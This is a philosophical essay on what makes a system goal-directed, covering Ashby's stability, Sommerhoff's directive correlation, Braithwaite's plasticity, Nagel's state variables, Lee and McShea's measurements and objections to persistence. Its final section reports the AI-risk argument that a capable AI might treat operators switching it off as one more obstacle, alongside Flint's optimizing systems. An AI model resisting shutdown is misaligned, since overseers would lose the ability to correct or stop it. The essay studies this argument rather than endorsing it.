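Ashby's approach gives no way to distinguish a goal from other stable states. A pendulum returns to its lowest point, a ball to the bottom of a bowl and a cat to its place by the fire. Ashby's most general claim was that every isolated system whose present state determines its next one moves towards equilibrium. Cosma Shalizi, in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, quotes this claim and calls it an overstatement, because some chaotic systems wander through almost all their possible states and never settle. Even with that correction, far too many things have stable states for stability to be a mark of purpose.

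Ashby accepted this for reasons that went beyond the worry about circular explanation. He used a psychological concept only if he could show it in objective form in non-living systems, and then only in that form. A concept of goal that excluded pendulums from the start would have broken this rule. He also held that science can deal only with what one person can demonstrate to another. Two observers can agree about where a pendulum comes to rest, but neither can show the other that it wants to be there. Finally, he thought he could explain why living things look purposeful without assuming that they are. Unstable arrangements tend to destroy themselves, so the ones we find are mostly those that last.

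These are good reasons for leaving purpose out of a theory of how brains adapt, but they do not show that a goal is the same as a resting state, since the rule about non-living systems was Ashby's choice of method, not a discovery. His own machine suggests a way to distinguish them. If we reverse a connection in the homeostat, it settles into a new way of returning to the centre, which no pendulum can do. Ashby called this a higher order of stability and did not treat it as the beginning of purpose.

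Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, define regulation in a similar way to Ashby. They start with a "good set" of states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. An agent is a good regulator if there are some starting states from which it and its surroundings remain in that set indefinitely. They argue that an observer imposes the set, so it is not a physical property of the system, and another observer might attribute different norms to the same system.

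Ashby's definition of stability does not require a machine to have a part that marks its limits, and a pendulum has no such part. The homeostat has relays that close at about 45 degrees, which an observer can use to identify its limits.

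## Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel: definitions by range of conditions

In the same period, Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel each tried to define goal-directedness more narrowly than Ashby's stability, again without assuming minds or purposes. Sommerhoff wrote on theoretical biology, Braithwaite was a philosopher of science at Cambridge, and Nagel taught philosophy at Columbia. In all their definitions, whether a system is goal-directed depends on how it would behave over a range of conditions, not only on its observed behaviour.

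### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

People call an animal's response appropriate when it suits the circumstances. In *Analytical biology* (1950), Sommerhoff gave this idea an exact form, which he called directive correlation. In a directive correlation, an earlier variable *c* influences both the response *R* and a feature of the environment *E* at the time of the response, and the goal comes about later only if *R* and *E* match. Sommerhoff called *c* the coenetic variable, from the Greek word for "common".

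Suppose the goal comes about exactly when *F*(*R*, *E*) = 0, where *F* measures the mismatch between response and environment. The earlier variable fixes the response by *R* = *f*(*c*) and the environment by *E* = *g*(*c*). Then *R* and *E* are directively correlated with respect to that goal, over a set of values *C*, if

*F*(*f*(*c*), *g*(*c*)) = 0 for every *c* in *C*,

and if *R* and *E* both change as *c* changes. Without the last condition, two things that never change could satisfy the equation just by happening to match.

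For example, a house at 20 degrees loses 0.2 kilowatts of heat for each degree that the outside air is colder. Its boiler has a sensor on the outside wall and supplies more heat as the air there cools. Here *c* is the outside temperature, *E* is the heat the house loses over the next hour, *R* is the heat the boiler supplies in that hour, and *F*(*R*, *E*) = *R* − *E*. The house stays at 20 degrees if *F*(*R*, *E*) is zero. The last two columns of the table show what happens if a stove that always gives out 3.4 kilowatts replaces the boiler.

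| Outside temperature *c* | Heat lost *E* (kW) | Boiler *R* (kW) | *R* − *E* | Stove *R* (kW) | *R* − *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 | 3.4 | +1.0 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |
| −2 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 | 3.4 | −1.0 |

The boiler meets the condition for all three values of *c*, and the stove meets it for only one. On a 3-degree night, though, the two houses lose the same amount of heat, receive the same amount and stay equally warm. They differ only in what would have happened on a milder or colder night. Sommerhoff counts hypothetical cases as well as actual ones because the coenetic variable takes only one value on any occasion, and a single match between response and environment could be luck. Calling the boiler's output appropriate to the weather implies that it would have been different in different weather.

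An observer can still test the hypothetical cases by waiting for another night. If the boiler can supply at most 5 kilowatts, it can match the heat loss only down to −5 degrees, so *C* cannot extend below that temperature. *C* is therefore an exact version of what earlier sections called the range of disturbances.

This range covers only changes in *c*, though. If someone holds an ice pack against the outside sensor on a mild night, the boiler heats the house as if it were freezing outside, and the house overheats. If someone opens a window, the house loses more heat, but the boiler doesn't respond because it has no sensor indoors. In both cases the change affects one of the two matched variables without acting through their common cause. An ordinary thermostat would correct for the open window because it measures the room's temperature. Directive correlation doesn't require this kind of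 feedback, but a system with feedback will usually be correlated over more kinds of change.

### Braithwaite's class of conditions

Braithwaite gave his definition in a presidential address to the Aristotelian Society in 1947 and worked it out more formally in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). He treats behaviour as a chain of causes and effects. The system's starting state and the conditions around it, which he calls field conditions, together determine the chain. For a given starting state and goal, the system's "variancy" is the class of all sets of field conditions that lead to the goal. Behaviour is plastic if this class has more than one member, and the larger the class, the more plastic the behaviour.

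Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, illustrates plasticity with a rat that finds the food at the centre of a maze from any entrance. To count the conditions under which a rat reaches the food, suppose there are three doors, each of which leads to the food and may be open or locked, giving eight combinations. A rat that tries the doors from left to right reaches the food in seven of them, and a rat that tries only the left door reaches it in four.

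The middle and right doors make no difference to the second rat, though succeeding in four cases out of eight makes it look fairly plastic. Braithwaite's field conditions are only those that make a causal difference, so this rat has one favourable condition, an open left door. The first rat has three: the left door is open; the left is locked and the middle open; or both are locked and the right is open. On this count the second rat isn't plastic at all, which seems right.

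Braithwaite gave two ways of finding out which conditions the class contains. One is to deduce them from knowledge of how the system works, as an engineer could for the boiler from its maximum output and the insulation of the house. The other is to infer them from the conditions under which similar systems have reached the goal before. We expect swallows to arrive in Africa this autumn, for example, because they have done so in many past autumns with different winds. We can predict their arrival if the class includes all the conditions they are likely to meet. Braithwaite thought explanations by goals were most useful in cases like this, since an engineer who has deduced the boiler's behaviour from its mechanism gains little by adding that it aims at a warm house.

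The inference from past cases extends the class to new conditions only so far as they resemble the old ones. A rat that has got past locked doors and hurdles will probably get past another locked door, but those trials give little reason to think that it could deal with someone who keeps moving the food. An engineer who knows the mechanism can more easily predict what it will do under unfamiliar conditions.

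### Nagel's state variables

Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), looked at how the parts of a system compensate for one another. He describes the system by state variables, a few quantities whose values at a given moment determine whether it is in the goal state. Suppose there are three, *A*, *B* and *C*. If *A* changes while *B* and *C* stay the same, the system leaves the goal state. But in some systems the change in *A* causes changes in *B*, *C* or both, and the new combination of values also belongs to the goal state. If this happens for every change in *A* within a certain range, Nagel calls the system "directively organized" with respect to that goal.

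In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Okasha describes Nagel's example, from *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (1977), of how the human body keeps the water content of its blood at about 90 per cent. Suppose 60 millilitres of water enter a woman's blood each hour and her kidneys remove 60. She then drinks much more, so that 500 millilitres enter each hour. If nothing else changed, her blood would become steadily more dilute, but her kidneys speed up until they remove about 500 too. If she goes without water, her kidneys slow down and her tissues release some of theirs. The range of intakes for which her body can compensate ends at somewhat under a litre an hour, the most her kidneys can remove.

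By 1977 Nagel was calling the two essential properties of goal-directed systems plasticity and persistence. As Tugby explains in *The property of goal-directedness* (2024), one can define both without referring to purposes, by saying which changes occur, which other changes follow, and what outcome results.

Nagel added that the state variables must be independent of one another, a requirement he took from Sommerhoff and called orthogonality. Any value of one variable must be able to occur together with any value of the others, at least within the relevant range. This is compatible with the rest of the definition, in which the variables have to change together, because the independence concerns their values at a single moment and the coordinated change happens over time. In the woman's case, 500 millilitres can be entering her blood while her kidneys are still removing 60. The high intake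 then causes the kidneys to speed up over the next hour. Diseased kidneys might not have sped up, and that would have broken no law of nature.

The requirement is meant to exclude cases like a marble coming to rest at the bottom of a bowl. The slope at each point fixes the force that pushes a displaced marble back towards the centre, even though its return might look like compensation. The marble can't be three centimetres up the side at one moment and be subject to that force only later, so displacement and restoring force are not independent.

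Nagel needed such a condition because he denied that goals belonged only to biology. Patrick Suppes reports in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that one of Nagel's arguments was that physicists can state classical mechanics in teleological language, as a theory about which quantities a moving body minimizes or maximizes. If so, the language of goals is too easy to apply, and a definition has to do more than pick out whatever can be described in it.

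Okasha finds the independence requirement somewhat obscure, and whether a system meets it depends on how one describes the system. Suppose we describe the marble by its position and velocity instead of its position and the force on it. A marble at a given point in the bowl can have any velocity, so these variables are independent. A push changes the position, the velocity changes as a result, and (with a little friction) the marble comes to rest at the bottom. Someone could reply that the velocity is merely how the marble gets back and doesn't compensate for the displacement. That may be right, but the reply relies on an understanding of compensation that the requirement was supposed to supply.

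### Mechanism, degrees and the choice of goal

Later writers disagree about which of these definitions refer to mechanism. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) class Sommerhoff's and Braithwaite's definitions as behavioural, and Nagel's as mechanistic, along with that of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. Tugby instead groups Braithwaite with Rosenblueth and his colleagues, because they based their analyses on patterns of behaviour. He says that Sommerhoff and Nagel added conditions about mechanism or about what is possible. Okasha describes Nagel as seeking a purely behavioural definition.

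Braithwaite's definition does not refer to the inside of the system, although knowledge of the inside may help someone to apply it. Sommerhoff requires that one earlier variable influence both the response and the environment, but does not specify how. Nagel requires parts that can vary separately and that affect one another, but these could be kidneys, valves or lines of code. His definition specifies a kind of organisation but no particular mechanism, and negative feedback is only one way to satisfy it.

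Nagel defended staying close to behaviour against the biologist Ernst Mayr, who held that a process is goal-directed if an internal program guides it, such as the instructions in an animal's genes. Nagel objected that we recognise goal-directed processes without seeing any program, so our judgement must rest on something else. Okasha correctly replies that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. The same reply applies to anyone who defends Braithwaite on the ground that plasticity is what we observe. Nagel's other objection to Mayr, which does not depend on what we can see, is that the knee jerk also follows a program, yet few people would call it goal-directed. Nagel also rejected definitions based on intention, since a tadpole turning into a frog has nothing much like a desire to be one.

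All three definitions allow for degrees, because each contains a set that can be larger or smaller. A boiler that copes with any night down to −15 degrees is directively correlated with the weather over more values than one that fails at −5. The two boilers are easy to compare because the larger set of values contains the smaller. But if one rat climbs hurdles and refuses to swim, while another swims and can't climb, neither set of conditions contains the other, and we would have to count or weigh the conditions to say which rat is more plastic.

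Counting the conditions is awkward. Kodaj discusses an objection by the philosopher Andrew Woodfield, who pointed out that we can make a class of conditions as large as we like by describing them more finely. A rat that finds the food from what we would call one starting state also finds it from a state that differs by a single molecule, so we can count two. Kodaj answers that we should describe the start, the route and the end in equal detail. This stops us from turning a rigid system into a plastic one just by describing its starting states more finely. But it doesn't give us a natural unit for comparing two plastic systems, and neither do Sommerhoff, Braithwaite or Nagel.

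Under these definitions, a system's goal is supposed to depend on how the system is organised now. Tugby notes that their defenders usually deny that a machine's designer chooses its goal, since a system that came together by accident could still be directively organised. Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that someone might build a weapon that turned out to be organised to kill innocent victims, so the designer's intention is not enough to determine the goal.

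The definitions given by Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel all leave the investigator to specify the goal and the set of conditions. Once both are specified, whether a system satisfies the definition is a matter of fact. If the goal is a room at 20 degrees and the conditions are frosts and draughts, an ordinary thermostat satisfies it. If the investigator adds turns of the dial to the conditions, the same thermostat fails, because turning the dial changes the temperature it maintains. None of the three definitions determines whether turns of the dial belong in the set.

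### Lee and McShea's measurements

Lee and McShea set aside the search for a definition and instead measured the persistence and plasticity of systems that most people agree are goal-directed. They treat persistence as a bias towards the goal. Suppose a system makes *N* moves, of which *n* bring it closer to the goal, and that a system moving at random in the same place would get closer with probability *r*. Then its persistence is

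*P* = (*n*/*N* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

A system that always moves closer scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. The correction for chance matters near boundaries. A bacterium at the edge of a dish will tend to move towards the centre whether or not there is food there, because it can't move further out.

To judge plasticity, Sommerhoff and Nagel had asked whether a system can reach its goal from a variety of starting points. Without a time limit, something that wanders at random on a line or a flat surface without barriers would count as perfectly plastic, because it eventually gets to any given place. Lee and McShea therefore measured how much longer the route becomes as the starting point moves further away. They plotted route length against starting distance, fitted a straight line with slope *S*, and defined plasticity as *Q* = 1/*S*. A system that always goes straight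 to the goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1.

Lee and McShea first applied the measures to *E. coli* bacteria in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. These bacteria swim straight, then tumble into a random new direction, and their straight runs are longer when the concentration is rising. Using camera recordings, Lee and McShea checked every half second whether each bacterium had moved up or down the gradient. Over most of the channel, persistence was about 0.04, meaning that only 52 moves in 100 went up the gradient. Each stretch with this score supplied more than 20,000 moves, so the bias is unlikely to be chance. Plasticity was 0.71 for one finishing line that they drew across the channel and 0.50 for another.

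In the other demonstration, a person searched for a hidden heat source under a metal plate by moving one finger along the lines of a grid, 17 units by 9. He made 40 searches, each starting at the centre. On average he first felt the warmth about four units, or ten centimetres, from the source. Within that distance, his persistence in each band was between 0.39 and 0.48. In the band from three to four units, 85 of his 120 moves brought him closer, compared with about 53 expected by chance. At moderate distances beyond four units, his persistence was between 0.09 and 0.26. He couldn't feel the source there, but he could see the edges of the plate and tended to search places where he hadn't yet been. His plasticity was only 0.18.

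That figure is low partly because Lee and McShea measured starting distance in a straight line, while the finger had to follow the grid. A source three units across and four units up is five units away but takes at least seven steps to reach, so even a perfect searcher would have scored below 1. Much of the remaining shortfall must come from the steps he took before he could feel any heat.

Lee and McShea concluded that goal-directedness comes in degrees, since both scores varied with the circumstances. They also concluded that it has at least two partly independent components, since the bacteria showed low persistence and high plasticity while the person showed the reverse. However, they warned against comparing the two species because the experiments were so different. This warning weakens their second conclusion, which depends on that comparison.

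Another reason for caution about the bacteria is that the two measures disagree. In a walk of equal steps along a line, with the same bias everywhere, they must agree. A walker with persistence *P* gets closer by *P* units per step on average, so it travels 1/*P* units for every unit of starting distance, and its plasticity is also *P*. By this calculation, bacteria with a persistence of 0.04 should have travelled about 25 units for each unit of distance, but Lee and McShea found slopes of 1.4 and 2.0. Unequal runs and the use of medians would account for some of the gap. However, Lee and McShea included only bacteria that reached the finishing line while on camera, and one that started far away could do this only by taking a fairly direct route. They saw no reason to expect this to bias the slope systematically, but the size of the gap suggests that it did.

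One of their thought experiments better supports having two components. One person keeps his goal constantly in mind and pursues it in tiny zigzags. His persistence is high because nearly every move brings him slightly closer, but the zigzags make his route very long. Another person mostly shuffles about at random but occasionally goes a long way straight towards her goal. Most of her moves are useless, but her total route is short.

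Investigators using these measures must also choose the goal and the relevant conditions. If a bacterium seeks both light and food, Lee and McShea would correct for the light when studying its search for food, and vice versa. They assume that the goal stays roughly in place and that neither the system nor its surroundings change drastically during a run. Moving the heat source halfway through a search, or telling the person to look for something else, would make the result meaningless.

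James's iron filings would score 1 on both measures, because they always move towards the magnet by the shortest route. Lee and McShea could accept this, since they set no minimum score for counting a system as goal-directed. But because they treat persistence as a tendency to move towards the goal from any point, they could measure it without pushing the system off course or blocking its way. Neither demonstration included an obstacle like the card in front of James's magnet.

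## Objections to persistence as the mark of purpose

Few people would say that iron filings have a goal, yet they score perfectly on Lee and McShea's measures. Things that settle into a resting state raise the same difficulty, which Bedau calls the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. They pass a test that philosophers designed for things like woodpeckers and guided missiles. A marble in a bowl shows plasticity because it reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and persistence because it rolls back if someone flicks it away. A pendulum also returns to rest after a gust of wind.

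### Marbles, pendulums and lakes

Nagel's independence requirement excludes a simple pendulum for the same reason it excludes the marble. When the bob is at an angle θ from the vertical, gravity pulls it back along its arc with a force of *mg* sin θ, where *m* is its mass and *g* the strength of gravity, so the displacement determines the restoring force.

Nagel did not make clear which variables must be independent, and Bedau tries several readings. If any two variables will do, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies as purposive, because the band's length changes with air temperature, which is independent of gravity. If there must be two independent restoring forces, a steel bob swinging over a magnet qualifies. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude that pendulum, but it would also exclude the body's control of its water, because the kidneys and the muscles, which release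 water, each respond to the blood and not to each other.

Another reading requires whatever pushes the system away from its goal to be independent of whatever brings it back. Bedau objects that this excludes genuine goal-directed systems, since in a healthy body the two balance. The objection is hasty, because the balance takes time. In Nagel's example, a woman's kidneys take time to adjust when she drinks more, whereas a pendulum's restoring force changes at the same moment as its displacement.

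The reading fails for a different reason. Suppose a stream brings 60 litres of water a second into a lake, and 60 spill over a rock sill at the far end. After a storm, the inflow rises to 500 while the outflow is still 60. The lake rises, and more water spills over the sill until the outflow is also about 500. The lake's inflow and outflow are as independent as the woman's, and they come back into balance in the same way, but nobody thinks the lake is trying to keep its level steady.

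After Woodfield criticised the requirement, Nagel added that the balance must come from how the system is put together, not from laws of nature alone. His example was the governor of a steam engine, whose spinning arms spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If someone unhooks the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any spread. Bedau answers that if someone smashes the bowl, the marble no longer returns to its centre either.

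Requiring a complicated causal connection doesn't help. Bedau imagines a pendulum that hangs from a balloon by a rubber band, over an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, while traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the band's temperature. He sees no more of a goal in this contraption than in a simple pendulum.

If pendulums and lakes have no goals, as we ordinarily judge, then persistence and plasticity are not enough for having one. A stricter definition could require a system to do what Ashby's homeostat does when someone reverses one of its connections, and find a new way of returning to stability. That would exclude pendulums and lakes, but also ordinary thermostats. Alternatively, we could accept that the marble has a goal. Nagel refused to, because calling nearly every process goal-directed would distinguish nothing. His reason is weaker if systems can be goal-directed to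 different degrees.

### Goals that are absent or never reached

Braithwaite's definition counts the conditions under which a system reaches its goal, so there is nothing to count if the system never reaches it. Tugby calls this the problem of failure. A machine that overcorrects may overshoot its target every time, and the definition doesn't distinguish it from a machine that has no target. In *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959), the philosopher Israel Scheffler describes a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The crouching is consistent with wanting to catch either a mouse or a bird, so it doesn't show which the cat is after.

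Woodfield pointed out that the definition ought to cover what a system would have done, for example that a cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared. This is close to Sommerhoff's definition, which already included hypothetical cases, but such cases are difficult to specify. A cat waiting for a bird might also chase a passing mouse, and a cat waiting for a mouse might flee if a dog arrived with it. We could add "unless something interferes with the pursuit of its goal", but then the definition would contain the word it was supposed to explain.

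Tugby finds that the most obvious versions of this reply either face counterexamples or become vacuous. He compares them with attempts to define dispositions such as fragility. A vase packed in foam is fragile, although it wouldn't break if someone dropped the box. Tugby therefore explores the idea that goal-directedness is itself a disposition that we cannot reduce to conditional statements.

Scheffler's case refutes any definition that requires success, but it doesn't show that an absent goal makes no difference to behaviour. We can learn little from one crouch, as from one undisturbed run of a torpedo, but someone could also watch where the cat waits on other days, or see whether it leaves when birds start singing in the garden.

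The same difficulty affects a recent measure of goal-directedness by Matt MacDermott and colleagues. It scores a system by how well one can predict its choices by assuming it maximises some quantity, such as the cheese it obtains. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, consider a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every move is then equally good, so a mouse that searches the whole maze scores no higher than one that wanders. A better test would use many mazes, only some of them with cheese, and a mouse that couldn't tell in advance which kind it was in. The searcher would then find cheese more often than the wanderer.

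### Side effects and neighbouring goals

A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees also keeps the butter on the table soft. It does both equally reliably across the same range of cold weather, so if persistence alone marks purpose, keeping the butter soft seems to be one of the thermostat's goals.

Experiments can rule out many such side effects. If someone moves the butter to the refrigerator, the thermostat does nothing to soften it. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which swim up and down over the day and so keep the light around them fairly constant. Wright believed that this also kept their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight. An experimenter with a lamp can separate the two effects, and Wright concluded that constant light was the goal of the behaviour and constant oxygen its function. Okasha says the benefit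 is more likely to be something else that varies with light, such as avoiding predators, but this correction doesn't affect Wright's method.

Testing for persistence can also identify a goal that nobody intended. If a lamp warms the metal strip of a thermostat set to 20 degrees by 4 degrees, the strip stays at 20 but the room settles at 16. When the disturbances tested include the lamp, the thermostat's goal by this test is to keep its strip at a steady temperature, and the warm room is a side effect.

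Rajcic and Søgaard raise the problem of finer distinctions between possible goals. Does the mouse want cheese, this particular piece of cheese, or just some ingredient in it? An experimenter can swap the piece or remove the protein, but another question of the same kind always remains. No test within a given range of conditions can separate two results that always occur together in that range. Behaviour can therefore eliminate a great many candidate goals, but it never narrows them to one. The remaining ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of what the system will do within the range, but it matters when conditions move outside it, as they did for the torpedo that met a noisemaker.

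### A standard of success

Suppose a thermostat's bimetallic strip corrodes, and the thermostat now holds the room at 25 degrees with the dial still at 20. We would call it broken, but it keeps the room at 25 as persistently as it kept it at 20 before. If persistence alone determines its goal, then its goal has changed and it is achieving the new one.

Bedau thinks the definition fails both here and in the equilibrium problem because it leaves out value. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance contains something like a marble in a bowl. The marble moves as any other marble would, but because its return to the bottom is good for the animal, it has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. Something can be good for a creature in this sense only if the creature has interests of its own, whether or not anyone else cares about them. Water is good for a plant. A whirlpool in a draining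 bath also needs water to keep going, but the water isn't good for the whirlpool because a whirlpool can't be better or worse off.

Bedau treats value only as a necessary condition for purpose, and he allows that the condition may be met if a suitable person believed or intended that the behaviour would be of value. Rosenblueth and Wiener's weapon, which kills innocent people against its designer's wishes, is a counterexample because its behaviour does nobody any good and nobody thought it would. Bedau could answer that the weapon only behaves as if it had a goal. This answer is consistent, but the people the weapon is chasing would still need to know how persistently it will follow them.

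Woodfield looked for the standard in inner states. In his view, our core concept of a goal involves wanting something, and we extend it to any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. This account works well for the cat, whose goal is whatever it wants, and makes failure easy to define. It works less well for other cases it has to cover, such as Nagel's tadpole. Okasha accepts that objection but thinks Woodfield may still be right that biologists are being partly anthropomorphic when they attribute goals.

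The relevant inner state may be hard to find even in machines. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and trained a second program to predict from a network's weights which task the network had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, but the evidence is weak. A different program might have succeeded, as they admit, and a network that sorts points into two classes isn't obviously pursuing anything.

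Wright explained goal-directedness in terms of causal history. On his analysis, behaviour is directed at a goal if it tends to bring the goal about and occurs because it tends to do so. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl fails the second condition, since it would start rolling the same way if the bowl had a hole in the bottom. A rat that presses a lever because pressing has brought it food seems to meet both conditions. *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* argues that some such behaviour is goal-directed on Wright's analysis, though it also finds that common sense links goals closely to belief and desire.

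If a system's history determines its goal, the corroded thermostat's goal is the temperature on the dial, because its makers chose the strip for its tendency to hold a room at that temperature. But then two physically identical boilers could differ in whether they had a goal, if only one of them came from a factory. Nagel and his allies, who looked only at a system's present organisation, could not accept this.

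All these proposals take the standard from something an observer can't discover just by disturbing the system and watching it return. This objection succeeds because persistence shows which state a system restores, but not whether it ought to restore that state.

### Goals relative to an observer

A more general doubt is that the observer supplies the goal. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its inputs. They argue that deciding whether a system meets each of these conditions requires an arbitrary prior commitment. For example, one could draw the boundary of a person holding a stick at the hand or at the tip of the stick. Similarly, a rule that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change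 in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change.

One objection is that persistence would let us attribute goals to a broken thermostat or a rock. If the thermostat's output never varies from 20 degrees, we can say that its goal is to set the room to 20, and we can say that the rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly hold that a score for goal-directedness measures only how well a model fits the system, not an objective property of the system.

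Someone has to choose the goal and the range of disturbances, but a result can depend on a choice and still be a fact. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, yet everyone who measures it from the platform will get the same answer. Disturbances also help us rule out implausible goals. If someone paints the rock to look like a loaf of bread, the rock does nothing to restore its appearance. If someone opens a window and the broken thermostat's output stays the same, it isn't compensating for the cold. Abel and colleagues note that observing a system's behaviour without intervening isn't enough to determine its aims, and they leave open how to choose a frame well. Their argument shows that we must state the frame, but not that all frames are equally good.

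Bedau had already rejected a cruder version of the view, in which a persistent system has a goal only if people are interested in its end state. Organisms that nobody will ever discover presumably have goals, and caring deeply about where a marble comes to rest doesn't give the marble a goal.

### Recent defences and rivals

McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, accept that the marble is slightly goal-directed. According to their field theory, a thing can persist because it moves within a much larger structure, a field, that can redirect it wherever it strays. For a torpedo homing in on a ship, the field is the ship's noise, which surrounds the torpedo. For a dung beetle rolling its ball in a straight line away from the dung pile at night, it is the Milky Way. The marble's field is gravity, and a hurricane's is a mass of warm, moist, rising air.

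How purposive a system is depends on how many levels of things within fields it contains and how many such hierarchies it has side by side. A marble has one level, while a beetle has many, with further hierarchies for finding mates, avoiding obstacles and regulating its body.

This restores the distinctions that Nagel feared losing, but the degree no longer measures persistence. A marble in a smooth bowl almost always reaches the bottom, yet it ranks below a bacterium, even though the bacteria that Lee and McShea recorded moved towards their food only slightly more often than chance. McShea contributed to both scales, but they measure different things. Field theory also needs a fuller account of absent goals. A mouse that isn't there emits nothing, so the cat must be guided by a lingering smell or by something inside its own head.

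In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) replace persistence with correctness. In their view, goal-directed actions are those that can be effective, timely and accurate, or else mistaken. One of their main examples is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, have no receptor for injuries but respond to a short amino acid sequence in collagen, a protein that reliably touches them when a blood vessel tears. Hill and colleagues call such a sign a marker. Another marker is stomach stretching, which helps to end a meal hours before the food has nourished the tissues. An animal that waited for the nourishment itself would overeat badly.

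A system can act towards something that isn't there by responding to a marker for it. The amino acids that mark an injury can also appear on a fatty deposit in an uninjured artery, and the clot that forms then blocks the artery. A cat at an empty mousehole may likewise be responding to a marker for mice.

The platelets that formed the clot in the artery did what they always do when they meet that sequence, so one could also call the clot a success, just as one could say that the torpedo succeeded in finding the loudest sound. Hill and colleagues call it a mistake because clotting has the goal of preventing dangerous loss of blood, and they take it as given that organisms have survival goals of this kind. They describe in detail how behaviour can meet or miss a standard, but the standard itself comes from the organism's survival, which brings them close to Bedau.

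Self-maintenance theories try to explain why survival should provide a standard. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue that persistence is not sufficient for purpose, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour. They distinguish these systems by where their norms come from. A cell continually rebuilds the membranes and enzymes that keep it going, and it falls apart if it stops. A thermostat doesn't build its own bimetallic strip, and its user sets the target temperature.

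Nahas traces the distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic purpose to Aristotle and Kant. A knife has an extrinsic purpose, which its maker or user gives it, while an organism has an intrinsic one, because its own activity is directed towards its growth, survival and reproduction.

This is a good answer to whose goal a system is pursuing, and it provides a standard of failure that doesn't depend on an observer. But the boundary is less sharp than it looks. McShea and Babcock point out that a hurricane produces an eye and an eye wall that help maintain the storm, although its parts don't regenerate one another as a cell's do. Some purposeful behaviour, such as the salmon's last journey upriver, also contributes nothing to the animal's own survival.

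Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, look for norms within behaviour instead. They treat error as a lack of coordination among an agent's goals and habits of perceiving and acting. In their detailed example, an infant sees someone hide a toy in a new place but reaches to where it was hidden before. This is a mistake even though the infant's survival isn't at stake.

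### What the objections leave standing

The equilibrium problem and the missing standard of success show that persistence is not a complete analysis of purpose. A lake can restore its level without having a purpose, and a broken thermostat can persistently restore the wrong temperature. To tell whether a system has a goal of its own, or whether it is working as it should, we also need to know about its interests, inner states, history or self-maintenance.

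These objections don't make persistence any less real. Bedau's marble follows the same path whether it lies in a kitchen bowl or in an animal's organ of balance, so his added condition about value makes no difference to how it moves. Two biologists could disagree about whether bacteria have purposes and still agree on how persistently the bacteria move towards food.

The other objections limit what we can claim about persistence. Because goals may be absent, a claim has to cover what the system would do as well as what it has done. Because of side effects and differences of frame, it also has to specify an end state and a range of disturbances. Someone then has to test whether the system restores that state rather than something that usually accompanies it. A claim that meets these conditions can be true of a system with no purposes of its own. On the self-maintenance view, a guided missile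 has none, but it still turns back towards its target after a gust of wind.

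## The argument that a person is one more obstacle

Some writers on AI risk conclude from the persistence criterion that a capable AI system would work to overcome an attempt by its operators to switch it off, as it would any other disturbance. Their critics accept that AI systems get around obstacles but deny that this shows how they would respond to people.

### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint stated the criterion in a form close to Ashby's. He calls something an optimizing system if it tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, despite perturbations along the way. In cybernetic terms, the target set is the system's goal and the perturbations are disturbances. Flint doesn't mention the cyberneticians, but his essay reminded one reader of Wiener-inspired attempts in the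 1950s to define purposeful behaviour as robust convergence to a goal.

His first example is a short program that computes the square root of 2. It starts with a guess *x* and repeatedly changes the guess so as to make (*x*² − 2)² smaller. With Flint's step size, the next guess is

*x* − 0.004*x*(*x*² − 2).

If someone overwrites the guess with 5 while the program is running, it moves back down to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. Flint is not quite right, though, that the initial guess can be any number whatsoever. If the guess is overwritten with −1, the program settles on −1.414, the negative root. With 100, the next guess is about −3,900, and later guesses grow without limit. Even this simple program recovers from only a limited range of disturbances, and a tester who tried only numbers between 1 and 10 would never find the limits.

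People cause some of the disturbances Flint describes. He imagines a team of builders in a closed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone comes in at night and removes some walls, the builders replace them the next day, just as they would after a storm.

A system that can overcome obstacles can still be vulnerable to changes in its own mechanism. A barrier across the slope of a valley can stop a ball from rolling to the bottom. If we add an intelligent robot whose goal is to get the ball there, we can expect it to move the ball over the barrier. Flint therefore counts the ball with the robot as more robust than the ball alone. But someone could disable the robot by cutting a wire, or make it take the ball to the highest point by changing a sign in its code. Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while it remains an optimizing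 system. The robot is retargetable, but a ball in a valley generally isn't.

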